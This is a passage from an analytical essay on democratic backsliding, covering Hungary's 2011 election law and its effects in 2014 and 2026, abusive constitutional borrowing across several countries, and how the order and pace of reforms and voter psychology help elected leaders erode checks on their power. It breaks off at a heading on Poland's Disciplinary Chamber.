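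That judgment covered the measures affecting the Constitutional Court. The two members of the Council of Europe's assembly looked more widely, at elections, the media, the courts and the new offices. In a draft resolution of June 2013, their committee described each concern as serious enough to examine separately, but found "the sheer accumulation of reforms" more striking. It asked the assembly to place Hungary under formal monitoring. The assembly declined that month and did not open the procedure until 2022.

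Outside pressure produced some concessions, but the restrictions on the Constitutional Court remained. In September 2013 parliament removed the power to transfer cases between courts. It also repealed a clause that would have let parliament impose a special tax whenever a court judgment cost the state more than the budget allowed. The Commission had objected that such a tax would lead the public to blame judges for the government's mistakes.

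### The 2011 election law and the 2014 result

Hungarians cast one vote for a candidate in their district and another for a party list. The 2011 law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and raised the share of seats elected in districts from about 46 to 53 per cent. Districts favour the largest party because the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, even without a majority.

The law also changed how votes for district candidates counted towards party lists. Suppose that in one district the Fidesz candidate gets 25,000 votes, the Socialist 15,000 and the green 5,000. Under the old system, the votes for the two losing candidates were added to their parties' lists as compensation. The new law kept this rule but also added the winner's surplus, so the Fidesz list would gain the 10,000 votes by which its candidate had beaten the Socialist. Compensation was meant to make the result more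 proportional, but now it partly made it less so. Scheppele found an Italian model for compensating winners, but combining it with Hungary's districts was new.

Parliament wrote the district boundaries into the cardinal law itself. The same law required parliament to redraw them if the number of voters in a district departed too far from the average, but a third of MPs could block the change. A future majority that suspected the map of favouring Fidesz would need Fidesz's votes to change it. The head of the election commission told the two rapporteurs that the commission did not know who had drawn the map, had not taken part, and had not learned what criteria the mapmakers had used.

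In April 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list vote, some eight points less than in 2010. It took 96 of the 106 districts and 133 of the 199 seats (67 per cent), exactly the number required for a constitutional majority. Priebus (2026), in *The 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections*, estimates that counting the winners' surplus votes usually adds five or six seats, so without that rule Fidesz would have lost its two thirds. The majority that wrote the election law thus used it to keep the power to amend the constitution, choose constitutional judges and rewrite cardinal laws.

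Fidesz's divided opposition was another reason. A left-wing alliance had 38 seats, Jobbik 23 and LMP five, and in most districts they ran against one another. Their division also kept them from petitioning the Constitutional Court, which required a quarter of MPs. That now meant 50, and the left and LMP together had 43.

The media rules gave Fidesz a further advantage, although nobody can say how many seats it was worth. The Fourth Amendment restricted political advertising during campaigns, and the Venice Commission thought this hurt opposition parties more, since the government had other ways to reach voters. The prime minister and the two-thirds majority also chose the people who regulated broadcasters. To change the election law, the opposition had to win two thirds of the seats under that same law, with less access to the media than the party that wrote it.

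However, Fidesz had no seats to spare in its two-thirds majority, and it lost that majority in a February 2015 by-election in Veszprém. In 2016, its attempt to amend the constitution over migration failed by two votes. Fidesz remained constrained by the two-thirds rules it had earlier relied on until the 2018 election.

### April 2026

Tisza, the party Péter Magyar had led for only two years, won 53 per cent of the list vote on 12 April 2026. *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) reported that Tisza had 138 seats with 98.9 per cent of the votes counted, and the final total was 141. Fidesz and its ally won almost 39 per cent of the vote and fell from 135 seats to 52.

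| Election | Winner | List vote | Seats | Share of seats | Seats above two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 262 of 386 | 68% | 4 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% | 0 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% | 8 |

Fidesz's election law later worked as designed for another party, Tisza. It won 96 districts, the same number as Fidesz in 2014, and many by large margins. According to Priebus, its winning candidates' surplus added more than 1.1 million votes to the party's list and brought it six seats. Without those six seats, Tisza would have had 135, which was still enough for a constitutional majority, whereas Fidesz had needed the surplus-vote rule to reach two thirds in 2014.

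The law favored whichever party came first, and Fidesz could count on coming first only while its opponents were divided. Yet Fidesz had given them reasons to unite. In 2020 parliament made it harder for parties to run a national list, and six opposition parties formed an alliance for the 2022 election, which they lost. By 2026 several older parties had decided not to run lists, leaving Magyar as the main alternative.

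Other advantages stayed with Fidesz. It still had the government's money and a largely friendly media, and its majority had redrawn districts in 2024 and abolished the limits on campaign spending in 2025. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, partly because government-controlled outlets either ignored or attacked him. Tisza won by nearly 15 points, but a party with a lead of two or three points might not have taken power.

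The election was also a poor test of the cardinal laws, the long terms and the Budget Council, because Tisza had the votes to change them all. Those protections would have been most effective against a government with 100 to 132 seats, enough to take office but not to amend the constitution, and Tisza would have been in that position if it had won nine fewer seats.

Some evidence suggests that Fidesz's appointees resisted less than their powers allowed. Commentators had worried that President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, would refuse to ask Magyar to form a government. Sulyok did ask him, and he signed every law parliament passed in the new government's first two months. But Sulyok had good reason to cooperate, because he faced a two-thirds majority that wanted him gone. He might have treated a weaker government differently.

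Fidesz had never made the constitution itself harder to amend. Doing so would also have limited its own freedom. When the new parliament met in May, Tisza gained the same power to amend it that Fidesz had used since 2010. Tisza's first amendment, in June, barred anyone who had been prime minister for eight years or more from holding the office again, which ruled out Orbán's return.

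## Does a foreign precedent for each provision show that a reform is sound?

When critics attacked the Fundamental Law, the Hungarian government often answered that other democracies had the same rule. Scheppele acknowledges that this was true of many provisions. Several EU countries have single-chamber parliaments. Hungary's parliament already elected the president when the country joined the EU, and nobody had objected. When citizens lost the right to challenge any law before the Constitutional Court, the government could reply that other European countries did not grant that right. The Venice Commission regretted the change but accepted that no European standard forbade it.

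Rejecting this defence looks like a double standard. A critic who accepts a rule in Germany has to explain why Hungary may not adopt it, and trusting Germans more is not a legal argument. The constitutional lawyers Dixon and Landau (2021) add in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* that few democracies fully live up to their own ideals, so their governments can be accused of hypocrisy or imperialism when they criticise others.

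One healthy democracy with a given rule is enough to refute the claim that the rule always destroys democracy, but it does not prove that the rule is safe in a country that lacks whatever offsets the rule's dangers elsewhere.

### Worst practices

International constitutional advisers promote "best practices". Scheppele uses the term "worst practice" for the opposite, a flawed rule that other governments can copy because a sound democracy tolerates it. Advisers seldom condemn such rules, since they can nearly always find a respectable country that has one. According to Scheppele, the main exceptions are abolishing presidential term limits and openly packing a court.

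Russia, for example, lengthened its president's term from four years to six in 2008. A Russian lawyer could cite France, where presidents had served seven-year terms for decades without becoming dictators. But François Mitterrand, who served two of those terms, twice had to govern alongside a hostile parliamentary majority, whereas Russia's only well-organised party supported Vladimir Putin.

Hugo Chávez's 1999 constitution for Venezuela borrowed more widely. It abolished the Senate, ended public funding for political parties and let the president call referendums on removing individual legislators. Many democracies have no upper house, many give parties little or no public money, and a leading international handbook discusses recall votes. Together, these changes greatly strengthened the president.

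Scheppele suspects that governments and their advisers deliberately look for such precedents. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, because similar rules can also spread when lawyers read one another's constitutions. But a precedent is equally weak evidence that a reform is safe whether the government searched for it or found it by accident.

### German districts and an Italian bonus

Scheppele's best-developed example is Hungary's 2011 election law. If one district has 80,000 voters and another has 125,000, each vote in the smaller district counts for more. The Venice Commission recommends that districts differ from the average by no more than 10 per cent, and accepts differences above 15 per cent only in special circumstances. Germany tolerated differences of up to 25 per cent. Scheppele reports that Hungary's new districts varied by as much, which let the government cite Germany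 in its defence.

In Germany, however, district results have little influence on how many seats each party holds. Under the current election act, the *Bundeswahlgesetz*, parties share the 630 seats in proportion to their list votes, and a district winner enters parliament only if the party's list vote covers the seat. In 2011, a party could keep extra seats if it won more districts than its list vote justified, but allocating seats by list vote still corrected most of the distortion from district results.

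Hungary fills its district seats and list seats separately, and a party keeps every district it wins. The Italian-style bonus for winners' surplus votes comes on top of that.

A small example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a country has 900,000 voters, nine districts and a 17-seat parliament. Each voter chooses the same party in the district and on the list, and support for each party is spread evenly within each region.

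| Region | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200,000 | 125,000 | 75,000 |
| South | 180,000 | 240,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 380,000 | 365,000 | 155,000 |

With equal districts of 100,000 voters, the north has four, which A wins, and the south has five, which B wins. A mapmaker who favours A could instead draw five northern districts of 80,000 voters and four southern ones of 125,000. Every district is within 25 per cent of the average, but A now wins five and B four.

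Under the German principle, the list votes give A seven seats, B seven and C three. The map affects only which politicians fill those seats. With equal districts, four of A's seven members are district winners and three come from its list; with unequal districts, the split is five and two.

Under the Hungarian principle, the nine district winners keep their seats and the parties compete separately for the other eight. Each party's list votes are added to the votes for its losing district candidates, which gives A 560,000, B 490,000 and C 310,000. The bonus then adds the margins of the winning candidates, raising A to 635,000 and B to 550,000. C has no winners, so its total stays the same. Officials then divide each total by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and award a seat for each of the eight largest results.

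| Rules | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| German principle, either map | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Hungarian principle, equal districts, no bonus | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Hungarian principle, unequal districts only | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Hungarian principle, bonus only | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Hungarian principle, unequal districts and bonus | 9 | 7 | 1 |

A majority is nine seats. With 42 per cent of the vote, A reaches it only if the country has both the unequal districts and the bonus. Either rule alone moves one seat and leaves A short. Under the German principle, the same unequal districts move no seats.

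The real effects were proportionally smaller, since one seat in 17 is a far larger share than one in 199. Fidesz won 96 of the 106 districts in 2014, so differences in district size cannot explain much of its victory. But its two-thirds majority had no seats to spare, so even a small distortion could have decided whether it kept the power to amend the constitution.

Scheppele's account of the German law also needs correcting. She writes that it permitted deviations of 25 per cent and required new boundaries only at 33 per cent. Those figures match a rule printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1990), East Germany's law gazette. By 2012 the text on the Bundestag's website set a guideline of 15 per cent and required new boundaries above 25. Hungary's act set a limit of 15 per cent, or 20 for special local reasons, so on paper its rule was stricter than Germany's.

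The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the Act on the Elections of Members of Parliament* (2012) listed Hungary's new districts among the act's improvements because the old ones had been even more unequal. It called the act "a good basis" for democratic elections. It also observed that the new system was less proportional than the old one, but no international standard sets how proportional a system must be. The unequal districts are therefore a weak objection by themselves, and what Hungary left out when it followed the German example matters more.

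Hungary omitted independent advice on boundaries as well as proportional allocation. In Germany, a permanent commission that includes the head of the statistical office and a federal judge recommends changes during each parliament, and an ordinary majority can enact them. Hungary had no such commission, and changing a boundary required a two-thirds vote in parliament. The result, according to the Venice Commission's 2025 opinion on Hungary's election law, was that some districts exceeded the 20 per cent limit and parliament failed to redraw them before the 2022 election, although its own law required it to.

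Since January 2026, Germany's act has set a tighter guideline of 10 per cent and a tighter compulsory limit of 15 per cent. A government that had copied the older figures could no longer describe them as German practice.

### Abusive constitutional borrowing

Dixon and Landau call a change "abusive constitutional borrowing" when it materially damages the "minimum core" of democracy, alone or combined with other changes, and its supporters use liberal democratic ideas to inspire or justify it. The minimum core consists of regular, free and fair elections between several parties, political rights for all citizens, and the checks needed to protect both.

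Dixon and Landau's categories describe what can go wrong when a rule moves between countries. Borrowing is *selective* when a government takes one part of an arrangement and leaves out the part that made it safe. Hungary's use of the German district rule fits this category. Borrowing is *acontextual* when the rule depends on conditions that the new country lacks. Polish and Hungarian leaders, for instance, said they were following a respectable tradition in which parliament, not the courts, is the main check on power. Dixon and Landau reply that this tradition relies on real debate and on checks inside parliament, whereas the ruling parties in both countries rushed through even sweeping changes.

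*Anti-purposive* borrowing adopts a rule but uses it against its purpose. Hungary did this when it turned compensation meant for losing parties into a bonus for winners. Rwanda reserved parliamentary seats for women, which usually broadens representation, but gave President Paul Kagame and his party the power to fill them.

A borrowed rule can also be a sham that has the name of a respected institution but little of its substance. Hirschl (2021), in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing as a Form Politics by Other Means*, describes this as taking an institution's form without any commitment to its purpose. The categories overlap, and the Rwandan seats could reasonably be classed as a sham too.

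Dixon and Landau usually call borrowing "abusive" only when it is done in bad faith. As signs of bad faith, they look for leaders who had never supported the borrowed idea before, who abandon it once it is law, or who avoid the normal procedure for passing it. Rafael Correa, for example, put environmental rights into Ecuador's constitution in 2008 without having campaigned for them, and then supported the imprisonment of environmental protesters.

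Scheppele (2021), in *On New Autocrats, Imitation and Flattery*, objects to judging a borrowed rule by its purpose. Almost every legal idea changes when another country adopts it, even in good faith. In the 1990s Hungary's Constitutional Court believed it was following its German counterpart, but it annulled nearly a third of the laws it reviewed, far more than the German judges did. The Hungarian judges had read the famous German cases, in which laws were often struck down. They meant to strengthen democracy, but some people still argue that they weakened it.

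Scheppele would ask instead how a rule affects people's ability to change their government. This is the better test of whether a reform is safe, because a well-meant rule can do the same damage as a cynical one. But the effects may take years to appear, so a lawyer reviewing a draft has to predict them. Evidence of bad faith can help, since it suggests how the government will use its new power.

### A fair test for a comparison

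The election example suggests three questions to ask about any borrowed rule:

1. What does the rule do in the country it comes from?
2. What limits the harm it could do there?
3. Did the borrowing country copy those limits, or does it have others that work as well?

The third question allows for differences between countries. Hungary did not need Germany's exact voting system, as long as something else stopped unequal districts from changing the balance of power. But a safeguard also has to work in practice. Germany's Weimar constitution, in force before the Nazi dictatorship, let the president declare an emergency and let parliament end it. It also let the president dissolve parliament. In February 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament on Hitler's advice, then issued emergency measures before the election, when no parliament was sitting to overrule them. A country that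 copied both the emergency power and its safeguard would still have been in danger if it had also copied the power to dissolve parliament.

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates the country's judges, and 15 of its 25 members are judges themselves. Other judges elected those 15 until December 2017, when the governing Law and Justice party gave the choice to the lower house of parliament. The party argued that a profession should not choose its own overseers and that Spain's parliament elected the whole of its judicial council. Both points have some force, since courts exercise public power and many democracies let politicians help choose judges.

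In Spain, however, each member of the council needs the votes of three fifths of a parliamentary chamber, so the main parties normally have to agree. Poland's law first required three fifths of the votes cast, but if that vote failed, an absolute majority was enough. Law and Justice held just over half the seats, so it could elect the members without any other party's support. It had already taken control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which might otherwise have reviewed the law. Dixon and Landau argue that many of Poland's and Hungary's judicial changes had some analogue elsewhere in Europe, and that the problem was how they worked in combination.

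Spain was not an especially good model anyway. Its three-fifths rule protected the council from capture by one party, but it also allowed a long deadlock. The parties could not agree on a new council for more than five years after the old one's term ended in 2018. A Polish reformer could fairly have wanted a way to break such deadlocks. A method that did not favour the governing party, such as choosing among qualified judges by lot, would have been easier to defend.

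In January 2023 Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed letting the Knesset, the country's parliament, override Supreme Court rulings against its laws with 61 of its 120 votes. Supporters cited section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets the federal parliament or a province exempt a law from many of the Charter's rights. The comparison had some basis. Canada requires only a majority of the members voting, so Israel's proposed threshold was formally higher. Israel's basic law on the freedom to choose one's occupation had also contained a Canadian-style override since the 1990s.

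But section 33 does not apply to the right to vote, and each use expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. No Canadian parliament can sit for longer than that, so voters can replace the politicians responsible before the renewal. A province can override rights only for its own laws, and no legislature can rewrite the Charter by itself. Israel's parliament has one chamber, which the government normally controls, and the country has no complete written constitution. Levin also proposed giving the governing coalition control over the appointment of judges, so the coalition could have both chosen the judges and overruled them.

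Canada's safeguards have not stopped Quebec from using section 33 repeatedly, including for a 2019 law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. Israel's government might have met part of the objection by protecting elections from the override and dropping its plan for appointments. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in June 2023 that he had abandoned the override, so we can't know how the Knesset would have used it. Two years before Levin's proposal, Dixon and Landau had listed Israel among the countries where politicians misused the Canadian model.

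### When a precedent is good evidence

Ginsburg (2021), in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, observes that most research on legal borrowing assumes it is useful at least some of the time. Dismissing every foreign example would make it harder for countries to learn from one another. A precedent is most convincing when the borrower takes the safeguards along with the rule, and when the rule has survived several changes of government in its country of origin. If only one party has ever held the power there, its restraint may be due more to the party itself than to the rule.

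Many countries together are also better evidence than one. Dixon and Landau propose comparing a wide range of democracies to see which features they share and where they differ, which they call "transnational anchoring". Some countries limit presidents to one term and others to two, so moving from one to two is probably acceptable. But virtually no well-functioning presidential system allows unlimited re-election, so a president who proposes it cannot dismiss the objection as a local preference. The method works less well for combinations, because every rule in a package may be common even if no country has them all.

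A rule can also be valuable without any precedent. Hungary's unusually open access to its Constitutional Court helped make up for having only one chamber of parliament. Comparisons with other countries made this access look dispensable because they left out the second chambers and other checks that many of those countries relied on.

Sometimes the same device has both a good precedent and a bad one. In 1991 Colombia used a specially elected assembly to replace its constitution, and Dixon and Landau judge the result clearly good for democracy. Chávez used a similar assembly in Venezuela in 1999. Many Venezuelans wanted a new constitution, but he wrote election rules that gave his side 95 per cent of the seats for about 60 per cent of the vote. The Colombian precedent was good evidence that such an assembly could strengthen democracy, but anyone relying on it in Venezuela needed to check how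 the members would be elected.

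## Why do the order and pace of measures matter?

Chávez's assembly gave Venezuela a new constitution less than five months after voters elected it. Most elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power move more slowly. In *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg examined periods since 1900 in which a country became substantially less democratic. In about 70 per cent of those since the mid-1990s, leaders who had gained power legally eroded democracy gradually. Coups, invasions and other sudden breaks accounted for a much larger share before then.

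### Salami tactics

The best-known name for a gradual takeover, "salami tactics", comes from Hungary in the 1940s. In November 1945 the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17 per cent. But the Communists soon controlled the interior ministry and its police, and the Soviet army occupied the country. In March 1946 the Communists and their allies pressed the Smallholders into expelling about twenty of their own MPs as reactionaries. Soviet forces arrested the party's general secretary, Béla Kovács, in February 1947. In May the prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned while abroad in return for the release of his young son. By 1949 the ballot had only one list of candidates.

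Hungary's Communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later boasted of slicing off his opponents like salami, though some accounts credit the phrase to Zoltán Pfeiffer, a Smallholder politician. After each removal, the remaining Smallholders could hope it was the last. The Communists also used arrests and threats, so this is a poor model of lawful change, but later governments have taken similarly small steps without using the police.

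In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why small steps work. He imagined a child whose parent has forbidden him to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a fight.

Suppose a general strike would do a country's unions 10 units of harm, and each of eight planned laws would do them 3. No single law would justify a strike, but the eight together would do 24 units of harm. If a strike would stop the whole series, unions that foresaw all eight laws would strike at the first. After five laws, a strike would do the unions more harm than the remaining three laws, which would do only 9 units. Passing the laws one at a time therefore works only if opponents do not know what is coming or cannot agree about it.

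Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, observe that defenders of democracy often disagree about how urgent a threat is and how to oppose it. Haggard, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, similarly concludes from sixteen cases that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

Schelling thought that boundaries of kind were easier to defend than boundaries of degree. A parent can more easily enforce a rule against entering the water than a rule against going deeper than ten inches. Presidential term limits set a boundary of kind, but there is no such boundary for the proper number of constitutional judges. This may help explain why advisers condemn abolishing term limits more readily than most other changes. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into several small ones, so that the defender can carry out the first few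 and show that the rest are serious.

### Aggrandizement and stealth

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described the modern, legal form of the tactic, which she called "executive aggrandizement." Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually through parliamentary votes, referendums or new constitutions. Bermeo found that this had become more common since the Cold War, while open coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common. Rákosi used the tactic to remove rival politicians, whereas these leaders change the institutions that rivals would use to resist. They can also say that voters gave them the authority to do it.

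Ozan Varol, a law professor, put more emphasis on concealment in *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015). Open repression has become riskier for leaders, both at home and abroad, so they turn to laws that established democracies also have. They sue critics for libel, prosecute rivals for ordinary crimes such as tax evasion, and adjust the rules for elections or surveillance. A court ruling in the government's favour can also help by making a measure look legitimate. When a newspaper loses a libel case, for example, most readers assume it printed something false.

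A leader may pursue aggrandizement openly, announcing it and winning a referendum on it. Stealth is also harder to prove, because a measure that looks normal may hide aggrandizement or just be normal.

### What a different order changes

Suppose a government wants four laws, one of which would fill the constitutional court with its supporters. An independent court has an even chance of annulling each law and decides each case separately, while a friendly court annuls nothing. If the government passes the court law last, all four laws must survive independent review, which has a one in 16 chance of happening. If it passes the court law first, only that law must survive independent review, so the chance of keeping all four is one in two. Defenders of the later laws can then also cite the court's approval.

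El Salvador's parliament replaced the country's constitutional judges before President Nayib Bukele sought re-election. On 1 May 2021, its first day in session, his two-thirds majority dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, along with the attorney general. Lawyers had generally read the constitution as barring a president from serving two terms in a row, but that September the replacement judges ruled that Bukele could run again, and he won in 2024. The dismissals were legally doubtful, and the old judges declared them unconstitutional the same night. But anyone who examined only Bukele's candidacy would have found a ruling that permitted it.

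The attorney general's dismissal also fits a wider pattern. Scheppele observes that leaders with autocratic ambitions often install a loyal chief prosecutor quickly, either to hold off investigations of themselves or to weaken their opponents.

A government may be able to greatly expand its power without capturing the court. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton 2023) models an executive who claims one new power after another before an independent court. The court can permanently end the process by refusing any claim, but it always grants a little more because it wants the executive to be able to handle real emergencies. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues 2024), a review of such models, adds that after a refusal the executive still keeps the powers already granted. The judges can therefore decide every case sensibly and still approve, over time,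 far more power than they would have granted at the start.

Each step can also change what people regard as normal. Turkey's constitution required the president to stand above parties. After voters elected him president in August 2014, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan campaigned for his old party anyway. In October 2016 Devlet Bahçeli, the leader of a nationalist opposition party, said that Erdoğan should either return to the constitution's limits or have the constitution changed to fit what he was already doing. Bahçeli's party then supplied the votes parliament needed to put the change to a referendum. Like the reviewer who updates the baseline after every measure, Bahçeli compared the proposal with existing practice, and by that standard it changed little.

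Early steps can also make later ones less risky for a leader. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2019) presents a model in which each act of subversion raises the chance that a leader stays in office after losing the voters' support. Without this advantage, an unpopular leader is certain to lose. If earlier steps have raised the chance of survival to 40 per cent, public anger at the next step removes the leader only 60 per cent of the time.

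Voters in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with someone better. If the challenger looks worse than the incumbent, they must accept either worse government now or less power to change it later. They knowingly accept democratic erosion under a very popular leader because a better alternative seems unlikely. A very unpopular leader expects to lose a fair vote and so has a strong reason to subvert it. Democracy is safest when the leader's popularity is between these extremes, but even then voters have to let an appealing incumbent gain some security in office. The model leaves out attachment to democracy for its own sake, so it probably understates resistance to erosion in countries where that attachment is strong.

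### Turkey from 2010 to 2017

In September 2010, 58 per cent of Turkish voters approved 26 constitutional amendments in a single yes-or-no vote. Some were clear improvements, such as letting citizens complain to the Constitutional Court about violations of their rights and ending the legal protection of the generals behind the 1980 coup. The package also enlarged the Court from 11 to 17 judges, and the council that appoints and disciplines other judges from 7 members to 22. The old judiciary had hardly been neutral, since in 2008 the Court had come within one vote of banning Erdoğan's governing party, the AKP. The European Commission called the package a step in the right direction.

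In December 2013 Turkish prosecutors opened a corruption investigation that reached the families of several ministers. Two months later parliament passed a law that gave the justice minister much more control over the judicial council and dismissed the council's staff. The Constitutional Court annulled much of the law in April 2014, but its judgments do not apply retroactively, so the staff did not get their posts back. That August Erdoğan, then prime minister, won the country's first direct presidential election.

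After an attempted coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency, issued decrees with the force of law and purged thousands of judges and prosecutors. The Constitutional Court dismissed two of its own members, whom the police had already detained. In October it ruled that it could not review emergency decrees, abandoning a position it had taken in 1991. The emergency was still in force in April 2017, when 51 per cent of voters approved a new set of amendments. These abolished the post of prime minister, let the president issue decrees in normal times and allowed the president to lead a party.

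Allowing the president to lead a party changed the effect of the 2010 appointment rules. Under those rules, the president chose 14 of the 17 constitutional judges, mostly from candidates nominated by other bodies. From 2017 the president chose 12 of 15, almost the same share, but now as leader of the largest party rather than as the holder of an office meant to be impartial. A lawyer who had approved the rule in 2010 because of the president's neutrality would have needed to reconsider it in 2017.

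It is difficult to say when Turkey stopped being a democracy. According to Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Erdoğan may have been an autocrat by 2007, by 2011, or only once he became president in 2014. Without an agreed date, an opposition has trouble rallying its supporters, and outside observers do not know when to raise the alarm.

### Why voters who value democracy may go along

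Voters often cannot tell what a leader intends. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models citizens who oppose authoritarian rule but do not know which type of leader they face. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants a broad reform to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who wants the same reform to take more power later. Both types may propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate, and voters then cannot tell from the proposal which type they face. Voters tolerate more when they want big policy changes and when they think closet autocrats are rare. Grillo and colleagues infer from this that people in an established democracy may be easier to deceive because they do not expect an autocrat.

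Poland's judicial reforms could plausibly have come from either type. Parliament had passed laws in the 1990s and 2000s to vet public officials for collaboration with the communist secret police, but the Constitutional Tribunal kept striking them down, and the courts went largely unvetted. When the Law and Justice party began replacing judges after 2015, it could present this as completing the vetting. Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, uses survey data to argue that many of the party's voters were committed to the rule of law and believed this explanation.

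Experiments in Poland offer some support. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, ran one around the 2019 elections. Uncertainty about a leader's motives made people with less experience of democracy more willing to re-elect a leader who was making sweeping changes. Another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, found that both government and opposition supporters judged a reform of checks and balances to be well meant if their own party proposed it and malicious if a rival did. If people judge intent by party loyalty, better information about the leader may change fewer minds than the model implies. Even so, participants were more suspicious of changes to checks than of an administrative reform.

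Grillo and Prato's *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* explains how a leader can attack an institution, partly back down and end up more popular than before. The leader first decides whether to challenge democratic norms and then how far to go. Between the two decisions, voters form an expectation of how bad things will get. They later judge the leader by what happened and by how it compares with what they expected.

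Suppose, for example, that the severity of an attack runs from 0 to 1. A leader who has started an attack can complete it, for a severity of 1, or retreat, which leaves the severity at 0.3 because some of the damage is already done. Voters believe that five out of seven leaders who start an attack will complete it, so they expect an average severity of 0.8. If the difference between actual and expected severity matters to them as much as the actual severity, a retreat feels like 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.2, which is better than no attack at all, at 0. A full attack feels like 1 + (1 − 0.8) = 1.2.

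Voters also differ over the leader's policies. In the model, each voter has a score, and the scores are spread evenly from −1.25 (strongly against) to 1.25 (strongly for). If the attack's perceived size is *k*, a voter supports the leader when the voter's score is at least *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Leader's choice | Severity as voters feel it (*k*) | Lowest score among supporters | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
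| No attack | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Attack, then partial retreat | −0.2 | −0.25 | 60% |
| Full attack | 1.2 | 0.55 | 28% |

Voters who ignored their earlier fears would give the retreating leader only 41 per cent. Relief adds 19 points, enough to turn a loss of support into a gain, while 0.3 of damage remains. In the model, if voters are unsure enough about their leaders' aims, even some leaders who dislike weakening democracy will do it for the popularity. Stronger courts can make attacks on democracy more frequent though less severe, because voters feel more relief when a retreat leaves less damage.

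Grillo and Prato point to Boris Johnson, who suspended the British Parliament for five weeks in 2019. His net approval fell from −7 per cent in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson accepted the ruling, and his net approval rose to +2 by the end of October. But he also reached a Brexit agreement with the European Union that month, which could explain much of the recovery.

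The model explains retreats better than it explains a steady accumulation of laws. Grillo and Prato contrast it with desensitization, in which each violation dulls people's reaction to the next. A leader whose voters were just getting used to violations would have no reason to back down, so the retreats in several countries suggest that desensitization is only part of the explanation.

### When governments move fast

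Israel's government made the combined effect of its judicial plan much easier to see by announcing all the measures at once in January 2023. People who objected to different parts of the plan joined the same protests for months. In March the government paused the plan. In July it passed one part, a law that stopped courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled that law by eight votes to seven on 1 January 2024. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a revised version of the plan's change to how judges are selected, to take effect with the next parliament.

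A large package of measures is more likely to succeed when opponents have no time or means to respond. Fidesz in 2010 and Chávez in 1999 faced opponents too weak to block them. Speed protects a government that may not keep its majority, as Fidesz found when it lost its two-thirds majority in 2015. A package can also carry unpopular measures along with popular ones, as Turkey's did in 2010.

A government has more reason to go slowly if its majority is thin, its courts are still independent or it depends on foreign goodwill. Many governments pass the largest changes soon after an election and smaller ones for years afterwards. These patterns come from a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has shown that they predict which pace a government will choose.

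### Plan or improvisation?

The Turkish sequence was probably less deliberate than it looks in hindsight. In 2010 the AKP was allied with followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, many of whom worked in the police and the courts. The alliance broke down, and the government blamed Gülen's followers for the corruption investigation and the attempted coup. On this account, the 2010 amendments had helped them gain influence over the judicial council, and the 2014 law was an attempt to regain control of it. A party with a seven-year plan is unlikely to have begun by helping its future enemies. The evidence of planning is much stronger for Fidesz, which drafted its programme while in opposition.

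Hindsight also affects which events people include. When they list steps towards one-person rule, they usually leave out reforms that worked against it. The same 2010 package, for example, created the right to complain to the Constitutional Court, and in April 2014 the Court ended a government ban on Twitter in response to such complaints.

As with borrowed rules, the intent behind a measure matters less for the harm it does than for predicting what comes next. An ideologue in Chiopris and colleagues' model would never use the new powers to become an autocrat, but the powers remain when someone else takes office. If a measure fails in court, a planner will probably look for another way to reach the same goal, whereas an improviser may give up.

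Many sequences stop before democracy ends. *Why Democracies Survive*, published in the Journal of Democracy in 2022, finds that in the century to 2019, democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. But the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, reported in 2025 that of 27 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, only nine still were in 2024. V-Dem's figure covers only declines still under way, so it excludes countries that have recovered. A critic who has seen two steps therefore cannot assume that the rest will follow. The unions in the earlier example could not wait for proof, however, because after the fifth law a strike would have lost them more than it saved.

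## When do European courts judge reforms by their combined effect?

A court can consider what several laws already do together, but it cannot annul a law because of what a government might do next. It needs a legal rule that applies to the laws' combined effect, and in Europe that rule has usually been judicial independence. A court's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can punish them and which cases they hear, so laws on different subjects can damage it together. The leading judgment is *A.K. and Others*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered in November 2019.

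### Poland's Disciplinary Chamber

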